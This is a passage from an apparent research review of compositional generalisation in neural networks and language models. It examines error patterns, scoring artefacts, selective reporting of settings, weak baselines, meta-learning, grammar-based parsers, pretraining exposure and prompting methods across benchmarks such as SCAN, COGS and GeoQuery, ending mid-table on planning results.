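A prediction made before looking at the errors is better evidence than a pattern found afterwards, because researchers can usually find some pattern in a list of errors. Bruns derived such a prediction from the hand-written RASP program described earlier. The program solves ReCOGS_pos with flat sentence patterns and needs a special rule to skip nouns that follow a preposition. Without that rule, it would take the noun nearest to the verb as the agent, even if that noun belonged to a phrase like "beside a valve". If Transformers also relied on flat patterns and had not learned the rule, they should make the same mistake.

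Bruns trained ten Transformers and examined their answers in the case where phrases are attached to subjects. To keep the comparison simple, the analysis covered only answers with a single error in the formula, for sentences with one verb and an agent to its left. Of the 767 such answers, 765 had the error in the agent, and in 740 of those (96.7%) the network had chosen the noun that Bruns predicted. For example, the correct formula for "The baby beside a valve painted the cake" contains `agent(5,1)`, because the baby is word 1 and the verb is word 5. The network wrote `agent(5,4)`, which makes the valve the painter.

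Sentences with two prepositional phrases allowed a more specific test. In "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", a network that misidentifies the subject of "drew" might choose either the stool or the table. The prediction was the table, because it is nearer to the verb. All 22 errors of this kind matched the prediction, although with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 84.6%.

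Bruns also predicted that a different construction would be hard for the same reason. In "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk", the phrase "in the container" separates the verb from "a chalk". Training contains sentences like "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container", but none with the phrase directly after the recipient. On 328 sentences with the phrase moved there, ten newly trained Transformers averaged 13%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. The networks did at least as badly on these sentences as on those with phrases in subjects, where the average was 19.7%.

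Bruns also suggested that if the networks lacked one general rule for skipping such nouns, teaching it with sentences about monkeys in containers might also help with phrases in subjects. Adding the 328 sentences to the training data left the score on subjects at 22%, not significantly different from before. This result fits a network that learns separate patterns for different kinds of sentence better than one that lacks a single general rule.

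The confirmed prediction also covers only a minority of the errors. At about 20% accuracy, ten networks each tested on the same 1,000 sentences would give roughly 8,000 wrong answers. Bruns examined 767 of these, about a tenth. Many of the others contain several errors at once, which Bruns does not try to explain. The result is strong evidence that these Transformers often connect a verb with the nearest noun, but weaker evidence that this accounts for most of their failures.

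A regular mistake of this kind also does not show that a learner has no grasp of grammar. People make a similar mistake, which linguists call "attraction", when they match a verb to the nearest noun instead of its subject, as in "the key to the cabinets are missing". The next section describes a network whose errors resemble those of people.

### Errors that come from the scoring

Some answers count as wrong because of the scoring rule or the test item. These can far outnumber real mistakes, so it is best to look for them before interpreting any other pattern.

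*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) reports the most extreme example. Under strict exact match, the pretrained model T5 scored zero on both the ordinary test and the generalisation set of COGS, because its formulas had spaces in slightly different places from the expected ones. When the scoring ignored spacing, T5 scored 99.7% on the ordinary test and 82.9% on the generalisation set. BART, another pretrained model, scored 78.6% on the generalisation set under both scoring methods. Strict scoring would therefore have put T5 far behind BART, although T5 did slightly better when spacing was ignored.

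T5's vocabulary lacks "<", so it cannot correctly write a database query that contains "<", even if the rest of the query is right. Before scoring, Sun and colleagues changed T5's marker for unknown symbols to "<".

Changing the scoring rule can raise one model's score and lower another's. On a random split of Spider, a set of questions about databases, using the official scoring program raised T5's score from 68.0% to 77.8% but lowered an LSTM's from 33.4% to zero, because the program rejected many of the LSTM's outputs as invalid queries.

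Other false errors come from the test items. Bruns notes that two nouns in the COGS test sentences, "monastery" and "gardner" (spelled that way in the data), are missing from the standard training set by accident, which affects 22 of the 21,000 generalisation sentences. A network trained from scratch has no basis for interpreting these words, so 99.9% may be the highest score it can reach without luck. Moisio and colleagues report that SLOG also contains a few sentences with two readings. "Whom did a girl give the cake that the boy forwarded a guest to?" could mean that the boy forwarded a guest to the cake. The networks have little information to tell them that this is absurd, and the benchmark counts only the other reading as correct.

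Some real mistakes have nothing to do with new combinations. On GeoQuery, BART added or dropped brackets in the random split as well as in the compositional ones. Neural-BTG, a model designed for compositional tasks, confused left and right even in SCAN's random split, where it scored 12.3%. The same confusion lowered its score on a compositional split. Comparing the types of error on both kinds of split shows which failures the new combinations could have caused, because an error that is equally common on both is poor evidence about composition.

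### Few errors and flexible categories

Error analysis has least to work with when scores are highest. At 99.5% accuracy, a test of 1,000 sentences leaves five errors. Suppose the sentences fall into ten groups of equal size and the errors are scattered at random. The probability that all five fall into different groups is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / 10⁵ ≈ 0.30.

There is therefore a 70% chance that at least one group contains two or more errors, which could look like a pattern. The remedy is to write more test items of the suspicious kind. For example, after noticing "Who froze?" among a handful of errors, one could test every verb that behaves like "freeze".

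A few errors can also matter more than their number suggests, because test sets contain many more items of some kinds than others. Only 20 of the 7,706 commands in SCAN's jump test contain neither "and" nor "after". A model that failed on all 20, including "jump twice" and "jump left", would still score 99.7% if it got the longer commands right. Such a model would be unusual, but the score alone could not rule it out. Reporting the error rate for each group would reveal the failure, and takes little extra work once the items are grouped.

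Trying many ways of grouping the same errors can also produce patterns by chance. With 20 unrelated groupings and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent pattern in pure noise. Wei divided the SLOG questions into ten kinds after seeing the results, but chance is an implausible explanation in that case because a few standard grammatical features separated 1,000 sentences without exception. Most patterns are much less clean, so researchers should look for them in one half of the errors and test them on the other half or on a new training run.

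Another safeguard is to use categories that someone else has already defined. Wei did this in a follow-up, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, to compare AM-Parser with a new system whose grammatical types specify whether a word combines with material on its left or right. Wei predicted that the new system would do better where phrases move to new positions, but have no advantage where they nest more deeply. In SLOG's own categories, it did better in all five cases that involve position and worse in all six that involve depth.

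The categories could not have been chosen to suit the results, but they don't establish what caused the errors. The new system was on average 32 points worse on depth, which the explanation based on direction does not account for. About 85% of the total loss came from two cases with nested clauses, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat slept". The new system averaged about 18% on these cases over ten runs, with standard deviations of more than 34 points. Its failures on them depended heavily on the seed, so the errors from any one run would have misrepresented the system.

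## Methods that solve one benchmark, tried on others

When results vary this much between runs, a published score depends partly on which runs and settings the researchers chose to report. Their choices can make a method look much better on one benchmark than it would on any other. Running the same method on several benchmarks is a direct way to check whether it does well on only one. Methods that do well on SCAN have mostly done much worse on other benchmarks.

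### Overfitting without seeing the test items

A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data that don't hold for new data. A research field can overfit to a test set in a similar way, even if no network trains on a test item, because researchers' choices carry information about the test set into their methods. Researchers know the rules that generated the test items and can design a network around them. They try many settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and may keep the ones with the best test score. They are also more likely to write up a success than a failure.

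Reporting only the best of several settings can make a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a researcher averages five runs for each setting. These averages have a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points. The highest of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winning setting will look about 7 points better than it is. With a hundred settings, the error grows to about 11 points.

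The usual protection is a validation set, a separate group of examples for choosing settings. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, point out that SCAN and COGS have no validation set that differs from the training data in the way the test set does. Researchers can hold back some training examples, but almost any reasonable network scores close to 100% on those, which leaves only the test set for choosing between settings.

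Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, openly report results from the best setting for each SCAN split, as the original SCAN experiments did. They argue that this shows whether a type of network can generalise under at least some settings. That is a reasonable question, but the score does not fairly estimate how the network would do on a new task, where nobody knows the best settings in advance.

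Their plain Transformer scored 97.6% on the around-right split. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) report 53.3% for a plain Transformer on the same split, and 5.3% for one with T5's architecture but not its pretraining. Zhou and colleagues measured 19.9%. The networks also differed in size and training, so how the researchers chose the settings may explain only part of the gap. But someone who read only one of these papers could get a very wrong idea of what Transformers can do on this split.

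Scores can also vary with the random seed. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, designed a network called Syntactic Attention for SCAN. With the best settings they found, it averaged 91.1% on the jump split. Because its scores varied between seeds, they trained it another 25 times, and the average fell to 78.4%. The median was 91.0%, since most runs were close to perfect and a few very low scores pulled down the average.

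Luck alone could explain the fall. The 25 scores had a standard deviation of 27.4 points, so an average of five runs, the usual number in the paper, has a standard error of about 12 points. Russin and colleagues explain all this, but their main table compares the median for their own network with averages for its competitors. They also left out runs in which the network got less than 10% of its training examples right. The median fairly describes a typical run, but someone who can train the network only once also needs to know how often it fails.

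### Baselines that were too low

New methods can also look good because researchers put too little effort into the old methods used for comparison. Kim and Linzen's Transformer scored 35% on the COGS generalisation set. They used early stopping, which ends training when performance on ordinary validation examples stops improving. Csordás and colleagues found that the generalisation score keeps rising long after that point. When they switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose to 65%.

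It reached 81% after a few more changes: fixing the learning rate, dropping a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, and changing how strongly the network weighs a word's position relative to the word itself. None of these changes would have seemed worthwhile on ordinary examples. Three ways of weighing position all scored 100% on the ordinary validation set, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. Changing the original set-up's seed from 1 to 2 reduced its generalisation score to 2.5%.

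In 2020, a specialised method that scored 80% on COGS would have seemed more than twice as good as a Transformer, but a year later a well-tuned Transformer did at least as well. The best specialised method that Csordás and colleagues cite for COGS scored 83%.

Their own 81% may be somewhat too high because, with nothing better available, they had to analyse the settings on the generalisation set. It is also below the 86% that a model could get on COGS without any structural generalisation, so the improvement doesn't show that the network learned to handle new structures. The success did not carry over to CFQ, where their best Transformers averaged 20% on the maximum-compound-divergence splits, compared with 19% in earlier work.

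### What the SCAN methods had built in

Many methods designed for SCAN separate the meanings of words from the way a command arranges them. In Syntactic Attention, one part of the network turns each word into a list of numbers independently of the other words. Another part, an LSTM, reads the whole command and decides which word to translate next. The choice of action depends only on the numbers for that word, which are the same for "jump" in "jump twice" as for "jump" alone. The network therefore can't learn that "jump" has its usual meaning only when it stands alone. When Russin and colleagues made these numbers depend on the neighbouring words too, the average score on the jump split fell to 42.3%.

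CGPS (compositional generalisation for primitive substitution) has almost the same design, but it adds a penalty during training that makes the results more stable. It scored 98.8% on the jump split. Both designs suit SCAN very well because each action in an answer comes from a single word of the command.

Other methods receive extra information about the task. Furrer and colleagues describe one that scored 99.1% on the jump split but needs someone to supply pairs of related words and actions. Another scored 99.9% on the same split. It trains on versions of SCAN with shuffled meanings, in which "jump" might mean LOOK, and then receives the true meanings for the test. A third method works out an explicit grammar from examples. It scored 100% even on the length split, but only after training on other grammars that closely resemble SCAN's.

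NQG, from Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, needs no such help and still scores 100% on four SCAN splits, including jump and length. It learns a grammar whose rules pair a phrase in the input with a phrase in the output, for example

⟨X thrice, X X X⟩.

It starts with one rule for each training example, which amounts to a lookup table. It then adds more general rules whenever they make other rules unnecessary and reduce the total cost,

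cost = (size of the grammar) − Σ log₂ P(correct output | input).

The first term favours short grammars, and the second penalises grammars that leave the right output uncertain. A neural network then chooses among the possible ways of applying the rules to a new input. NQG learns SCAN's rules from examples, but its designers chose a rule format that SCAN's rules fit perfectly.

### The same methods on other data

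Shaw and colleagues split GeoQuery, whose answers are short database queries, into training and test sets in several ways. Their template split keeps whole query patterns out of the training set, and their maximum-divergence split adapts the CFQ approach to natural data. The table combines their results with Sun and colleagues' results for a plain Transformer trained from scratch on the same splits.

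| Split | Plain Transformer | Syntactic Attention | CGPS | NQG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 0.1% | 91.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 100% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary | 82.3% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 76.8% |
| GeoQuery, template | 56.7% | 70.6% | 32.8% | 61.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.3% | 37.4% |
| GeoQuery, maximum divergence | 37.9% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 41.1% |

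CGPS is nearly perfect on the jump split but worse than the plain Transformer on every GeoQuery split. Syntactic Attention does well on the template split but gets nothing right on the maximum-divergence split. NQG beats the Transformer on all three compositional splits of GeoQuery, but only by 3 to 15 points, compared with almost 100 on SCAN. It also has the advantage of a pretrained language model, which it uses to choose between rules.

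The results on CFQ are similar. Furrer and colleagues measured 7.1% for CGPS on the maximum-compound-divergence splits, compared with 17.8% for a Transformer and 14.9% for an LSTM. CGPS can only produce output symbols that correspond to a word in the input, and nothing in an English question corresponds to the query word SELECT, so they had to adapt the task by putting extra symbols in front of each question.

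CGPS substitutes one word for another, and few questions in the hardest CFQ splits need only that. Furrer and colleagues accept that this would explain a small gain, but it doesn't explain why CGPS did worse than networks without any special mechanism, or why it fell even further behind on splits with moderate divergence.

NQG's worst results came on Spider, where the answers are queries in the database language SQL. It scored 1.3% even on a random split, so new combinations were not the main difficulty. In SQL, the translation of one phrase is often scattered over several parts of the query, and rules that pair a phrase with a phrase can't express this. Most of the rules NQG learned from Spider did little more than swap the names of tables, columns and values.

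Even within SCAN, a high score on one split is a poor predictor of scores on the others. Furrer and colleagues found that a plain Transformer scored 99.6% on the turn-left split but 1.0% on jump, while T5 scored 62.0% on turn-left and 99.5% on jump.

Chaabouni and colleagues had more success in carrying over an improvement from SCAN, although they had to choose it carefully. They changed a Transformer so that each layer could learn how much weight to give to information from other words, and so that the network could learn preferences based on the distance between words. Together, these changes raised the score on SCAN's jump split from 3.4% to 43.0%. They made almost no difference to German-to-English translation with plenty of training data, where the BLEU score went from 34.64 to 34.66.

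The changes did help where data were scarce. Translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala improved by 4% to 13%, although the largest gain was only from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU. The changes also helped in a French version of the jump split, in which eight nouns appeared in training with only one adjective each. Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it, and the network had seen "réponse spécifique", for example, but never "nouvelle réponse". The modified network produced the right adjective and noun 14% more often than the plain one.

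Chaabouni and colleagues selected this variant because it was the only one that did not do worse on German. Another variant, which limits how far apart two words can be and still affect each other, scored 33.6% on SCAN's jump split but made all the Nepali and Sinhala translations worse, so they could not have identified the useful variant from SCAN scores alone.

### How far the benchmarks agree

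Sun and colleagues examined whether compositional benchmarks favour the same models. They tested six modelling approaches (two kinds of LSTM, a Transformer, T5, BART and the specialised Neural-BTG) on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they calculated the concurrence, which is the correlation between the models' scores on the two splits.

Their measure of correlation, Kendall's tau, depends only on how each split ranks the models. For every pair of models, one checks whether both splits put the same model ahead. Then

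τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs of models).

Suppose models A, B, C and D score 90, 80, 60 and 40 on one split, and 70, 75, 20 and 30 on another. A and B swap order between the splits, as do C and D, but the other four pairs keep the same order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. τ ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The average concurrence between different splits was 0.22. Six models make 15 pairs, so this corresponds to about nine agreements and six disagreements. Repeated runs on the same split had an average concurrence of 0.76, or about 13 agreements and two disagreements. Random variation between runs therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between splits.

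Earlier work on question answering counted a concurrence of 0.8 as high. Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 because even a split's concurrence with itself averaged less than 0.8. Only ten of the 153 pairs exceeded the lower threshold, and five of those include a random split. GeoQuery's random split, for example, has a concurrence of 0.84 with Spider's template split. Some of the highest concurrence may therefore arise because some models are better at the task whether or not the combinations are new.

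| Pairs of splits | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| Both from natural data | 0.54 |
| Both from synthetic data | 0.22 |
| One natural, one synthetic | 0.19 |
| Same data, different kind of split | 0.38 |
| Different data, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

The natural datasets agree much better with one another than the synthetic ones do. But GeoQuery and Spider both require models to turn questions into database queries, and Shaw and colleagues made the compositional splits for both. Similar tasks may explain some of the agreement.

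Models can also score very differently on two splits of the same dataset, or on the same split of two related datasets. T5 scored 95.0% on SCAN's jump split but 34.3% on its template split, which withholds from training all commands that fit a certain pattern. BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's jump split but 67.6% on the jump split of NACS, the reversed version of SCAN, although NACS was harder for Bastings and colleagues' networks.

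The study ranked only six models, so some rankings could agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of six models reach a τ of 0.7 about 3% of the time, which would be about four of the 153 pairs. Kendall's tau also ignores the size of the differences between scores. On SCAN's jump split, five of the six models scored 0.4% or less, so ten of the 15 comparisons between models depend on fractions of a percentage point. However, Sun and colleagues checked whether very hard or very easy splits had unusual concurrence values, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.026). The study also left out the specialised methods with the highest SCAN scores because Sun and colleagues considered them too narrow.

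Good benchmarks can rank models differently if they test separate abilities, as using a new word and producing longer answers may be. In that case, splits of the same kind should agree well across datasets. But the agreement between length splits is low, although "length" may involve different difficulties in SCAN and in Spider. Either way, a high score on one split is weak evidence of a general ability to compose.

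### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to teach a standard Transformer the general skill of composing. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, the network trains on a series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, it receives a few example instructions with their answers and has to answer new instructions in the same invented language. Because the meanings change from task to task, the network has to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. After 100,000 tasks, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and tested it on a new grammar.

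Twenty-five people took the same test. In one version of the language, "dax" stands for a red circle and "wif" for a green one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. After 14 examples, people answered new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers according to their probabilities, and 100% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer.

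The network also made some of the same mistakes as people. One was translating each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. This accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Roughly the same instructions were difficult for both.

This match is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. They also picked the most systematic of ten training runs for the comparison. A network trained without the mistakes predicted people's answers less well. A symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same tendencies to err predicted them about as well as the network trained with the mistakes. The experiment shows that a standard network can learn this mixture of rules and errors, but not that people learn it in the same way.

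For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created the training tasks by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. The table compares networks trained on these tasks with the same kind of Transformer after ordinary training. Accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, around right | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, opposite right | 0.0% | 99.9% |
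| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The meta-learning networks got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural cases of COGS. They scored 99.1% on the other 18 COGS cases, so their average over all 21, weighted equally, would be about 85% (18/21 × 99.1%), not far above the well-tuned Transformer's 81%.

This pattern reflects the networks' training. Exchanging the meanings of words teaches a network to use unfamiliar words, but gives it no practice with longer commands or new structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this, writing that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the individual test items are new. They also had to decide which words were interchangeable, so the networks did not learn that part of the ability themselves.

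Later work has not removed the need for that help. MIRAGE does well even on SCAN's length split, but it must be given the grammar, which Lake and Baroni's network infers from examples. Vegner and colleagues' objection to behavioural tests also applies to the comparison with people.

### The case for built-in structure

If networks learn only the kinds of composition they have practised, it may be better to build composition into the model. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* argues for this. A parser works out how the parts of a sentence fit together and builds the meaning from them, so the same mechanism applies to new arrangements of familiar parts. The strongest results for this approach are on structural generalisation, where ordinary networks are weakest. On SLOG, for example, AM-Parser scores 30 points higher than a plain Transformer.

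Natural text is a harder test, because people can phrase the same question in many ways that a grammar doesn't cover. Shaw and colleagues therefore combined NQG with T5, using NQG's answer if its grammar can produce one and T5's otherwise.

| Split | T5 alone | NQG and T5 | Share NQG can answer | NQG's accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 14.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary | 92.9% | 92.9% | 80.2% | 95.7% |
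| GeoQuery, template | 87.0% | 88.8% | 64.5% | 95.8% |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1% | 52.2% | 43.3% | 86.4% |
| GeoQuery, maximum divergence | 54.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% | 94.1% |
| Spider, random | 82.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% | 87.5% |

NQG's grammar adds much more to T5's accuracy on GeoQuery's length split than on the maximum-divergence split. On the length split, NQG answers 43.3% of the questions and gets 86.4% of those right, which is 37.4% of the whole test. Using these answers in place of T5's raises total accuracy by 13.1 points, so T5's correct answers to the same questions must make up about 37.4 − 13.1 = 24.3% of the test. T5's accuracy on those questions is therefore 24.3/43.3 ≈ 56%, compared with NQG's 86%. On the maximum-divergence split, the same calculation gives 89% for T5 and 94% for NQG.

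These results support built-in structure as long as it fits the data. Sun and colleagues tested six models on the COGS generalisation set, and Neural-BTG, which also has a built-in grammar, scored lowest at 2.8%. A rigid grammar can be worse than none if the task doesn't follow it. The combined system avoids this by using T5 whenever the grammar has no answer, but the grammar doesn't help on those questions, which make up more than 98% of Spider.

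## Pretrained models and combinations that may not be new

T5 could answer many of the questions that NQG's grammar missed, partly because it had already learned from a huge collection of English web pages. A compositional split doesn't affect what a model learned before the benchmark, so a pretrained model may already know the held-out combinations. If it does, a correct answer is not evidence that it can handle new combinations.

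Pretraining can expose a model to what a benchmark holds out in three ways. The model may have seen the held-out word in other contexts, as with "hedgehog", which appears only once in the COGS training set. It may have seen the held-out structure, since subjects like "the cake on the table" are common in ordinary English. Or its pretraining data may include the benchmark itself, because SCAN and COGS are public and the web pages in that data could contain copies of their test answers.

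These kinds of exposure call for different remedies. Replacing "hedgehog" with an invented word removes the model's experience with the word and makes any memorised answer wrong, but leaves the sentence structure as familiar as before. Writing new test sentences with the old words guards only against memorised answers. Familiar structures are the hardest to rule out. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that ruling them out for the nested phrases in COGS would mean deleting every sentence with three or more such phrases from the pretraining data and retraining the model. Many developers don't publish these data. Even when they do, according to Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, the data are so large that one can hardly check for more than exact matches.

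The three also differ in how much they reveal about the test answers. A copy of the test set contains the answers, but web pages about hedgehogs don't contain COGS formulas, so a model trained on those pages still has to learn to translate sentences into those formulas.

### Replacing the held-out words

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on COGS, and it scored 83.3% on the generalisation set. To measure the effect of familiar words, they then replaced the 21 held-out words in both the sentences and the formulas, and fine-tuned T5 again from the same starting point.

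In one experiment, the replacements were nonsense strings, such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", that a search had shown were absent from T5's pretraining text. T5 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so it splits a string like "bahufowu" into several familiar pieces. In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced each held-out word with a single new token, which they added to the list after pretraining, so T5 had learned nothing about these tokens during pretraining.

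The score fell to 64–69% with nonsense strings and to 6–32% with new tokens, depending on the tokens' initial embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

The replacements could affect only lexical generalisation, where T5 had earned nearly all its points. With the original words, it scored 96.3% on the lexical cases and 5.3% on the structural ones, and the largest version of T5 scored 0.6% on the structural cases. T5's pretraining text must have included many subjects with attached phrases, so pretraining on a structure doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in a new task. The notation may matter, since the T5 that Jabbar and colleagues tested scored 76% on such subjects in the ReCOGS format.

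Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to SCAN's turn-left split and two splits of GeoQuery, again using nonsense strings. Scores dropped sharply for the pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for networks trained from scratch. This makes sense, because "river" and "dvalcxw" are equally meaningless to an untrained network. The pretrained models had therefore lost an advantage that came from learning the words in pretraining, and the rules had not become harder to learn. But one of the GeoQuery splits was the ordinary random split, which doesn't hold out any combinations. What a model learned about rivers in pretraining can help it answer questions about geography whether or not the combinations are new.

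### Whether the strings are hard for other reasons

One objection is that odd strings cause errors that have nothing to do with composition. T5 has to copy "bahufowu" into the formula piece by piece, and under exact match a single wrong piece makes the whole answer wrong. Results from networks trained from scratch can't settle this, because those networks usually have one symbol for each whole word.

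Kim and colleagues included a better control: 12,000 extra test sentences in which the replaced words appear only in the kinds of position they had in training. If the training set contains "The bahufowu ate the cake", the control might contain "The bahufowu ate the donut". A model that has trouble with the strings themselves will do badly on these sentences too, while one that has trouble with new combinations will do badly only when the word moves to a new position.

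| Model and form of the held-out words | Familiar positions | New positions (lexical cases) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, ordinary English words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| T5-base, nonsense strings (four kinds) | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| T5-base, new tokens, random starting values | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| T5-base, new tokens, average of existing values | 37.9% | 7.0% |
| T5-small, new tokens, pretrained | 80.2% | 32.6% |
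| T5-small, new tokens, not pretrained | 90.2% | 87.4% |

The objection holds for nonsense strings. T5 did slightly better in new positions than in familiar ones with all four kinds of string, so difficulty with the strings themselves can account for the whole loss. This weakens Kim and colleagues' conclusion, because the fall from 83% to between 64% and 69% shows that T5 does better with familiar words than with unfamiliar ones, but it isn't evidence that the original score depended on earlier exposure to "hedgehog" as an object.

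With the new tokens, however, accuracy drops by more than 30 points when the word moves to a new position, even though each token is a single unit that T5 doesn't have to assemble from pieces. T5 could write the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one.

Lack of earlier exposure can't explain this drop. The T5-small without pretraining had no exposure to any word before COGS, yet it got 87.4% right in new positions, compared with 32.6% for the pretrained version. A more likely explanation is that pretraining adapts the whole network to its existing tokens, so it handles new ones poorly. The effect did not grow steadily with the amount of pretraining. Versions of T5-small pretrained on 50 million and 100 million tokens scored 52% and 79% on the full generalisation set.

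The low scores with new tokens are therefore a poor estimate of how well T5 handles new words in ordinary use, where they appear as strings of letters. The scores are better evidence about whether T5 works by applying rules to symbols. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that worked this way would do equally well however the network represented the symbols, and T5 does not.

Tests of later models also suggest that odd strings need not be the main problem. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models received the formal rules of 35 games and had to work out the position several moves later. Renaming the terms in the rules lowered scores only mildly, with random strings doing the least harm and dictionary words with misleading meanings doing the most. If awkward tokens were the main cause, random strings should have done the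 most harm. Researchers can also avoid unusual letter sequences when they invent words. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) describes joining short tokens from the model's vocabulary to do this.

### Least-to-most prompting on SCAN

Large language models can attempt a benchmark without any training on it, using only a few examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on the length split of SCAN. The model scored 16.7% with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with the paper's method, least-to-most prompting.

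The method has two stages. In the first, the prompt shows how to break long commands into shorter ones, and the model does the same with a new command. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes

1. "look right"
2. "look around right"
3. "look around right thrice"
4. "walk twice".

In the second stage, the model translates these one at a time. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next step, so when the model translates "look around right thrice", the prompt already contains the translation of "look around right".

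The prompt gave the model a lot of help, with eight examples of how to break up commands and 14 of how to translate them. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command. Fourteen were enough because SCAN's grammar has only about 20 rules. The model still had to apply the examples to 3,920 longer commands, and it made just 13 mistakes. In seven of them it read "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around".

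The result depended heavily on the first stage, breaking up commands. A chain-of-thought prompt that worked through the same 14 translation examples step by step, but had no examples of breaking up commands, scored 16.2%. The model could follow a decomposition that people had designed, but rarely succeeded without one. The full prompt also needed a capable model, since an earlier one, code-davinci-001, scored only 60.7% with it.

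The output format also shortened what the model had to write. The model wrote "LOOK" * 2 where SCAN expects LOOK LOOK, and a script expanded the result. This helps on a test of long outputs, but it doesn't explain the difference between the prompts, since they all used this format. In a separate test, the model expanded such expressions correctly 99.7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues report the same success rate on SCAN's other splits, but these splits mean little with such a prompt, because one of its 14 translation examples is "jump left", a combination that the jump split withholds from training. Memorised test answers probably don't explain the high score, since they should have raised the score with the ordinary prompt too.

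Russin and colleagues cite this result as part of their evidence that compositionality can emerge in a model trained to predict the next word. They describe the method as giving examples in order of difficulty and don't mention its decomposition stage. The score is good evidence that the model could apply rules it had been shown, but much weaker evidence that it could work out for itself how to divide a problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN is easy to break up and that a prompt designed for one kind of problem doesn't carry over well to others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their method raised the score only from 60.9% with chain-of-thought prompting to 62.4%. When someone broke up the problems by hand, the model could solve almost all of those it had failed.

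### Questions made from known parts

Schmidt and colleagues couldn't establish what a model had never encountered, so they instead made sure it had seen all the parts of a question and tested whether it could combine them. In CompoST, a model translates English questions into database queries. One question asks who is married to a child of Marian Shields Robinson and is also a parent of Malia Obama. Two simpler questions, one about the spouse of Robinson's child and one about the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama, contain everything needed to answer it.

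The full questions combine up to nine facts. Schmidt and colleagues made three versions of the benchmark, in which the training questions contain at most 75%, 50% or 25% of the facts in the full question. The best model, GPT-4o-mini after further training on CompoST, got F1 scores of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 on the three tests. An F1 score reaches 1 when a query returns all the right answers and no wrong ones. On its training questions, the model scored at least 0.92 in every version.

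Schmidt and colleagues also put the relevant simpler questions and their queries directly in the prompt. The best scores were then 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51, so this helped most when the test was furthest from the training questions.

Earlier exposure can explain high scores more easily than low ones like these. If GPT-4o-mini had already been trained on some of the test questions, it should have scored higher. However, the test questions are longer than the training questions as well as being new combinations, so the low scores could be due to length, new combinations or both. The strongest of the five models Schmidt and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

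### Newer models on renamed tasks

Newer models do much better than older ones when the names in a task change. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 planning tasks from eight areas, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each task lists the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. The model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They generated new tasks, so no model could have memorised the solutions. In a second version, they replaced every name with a random string, which doesn't change the task's logic.

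| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
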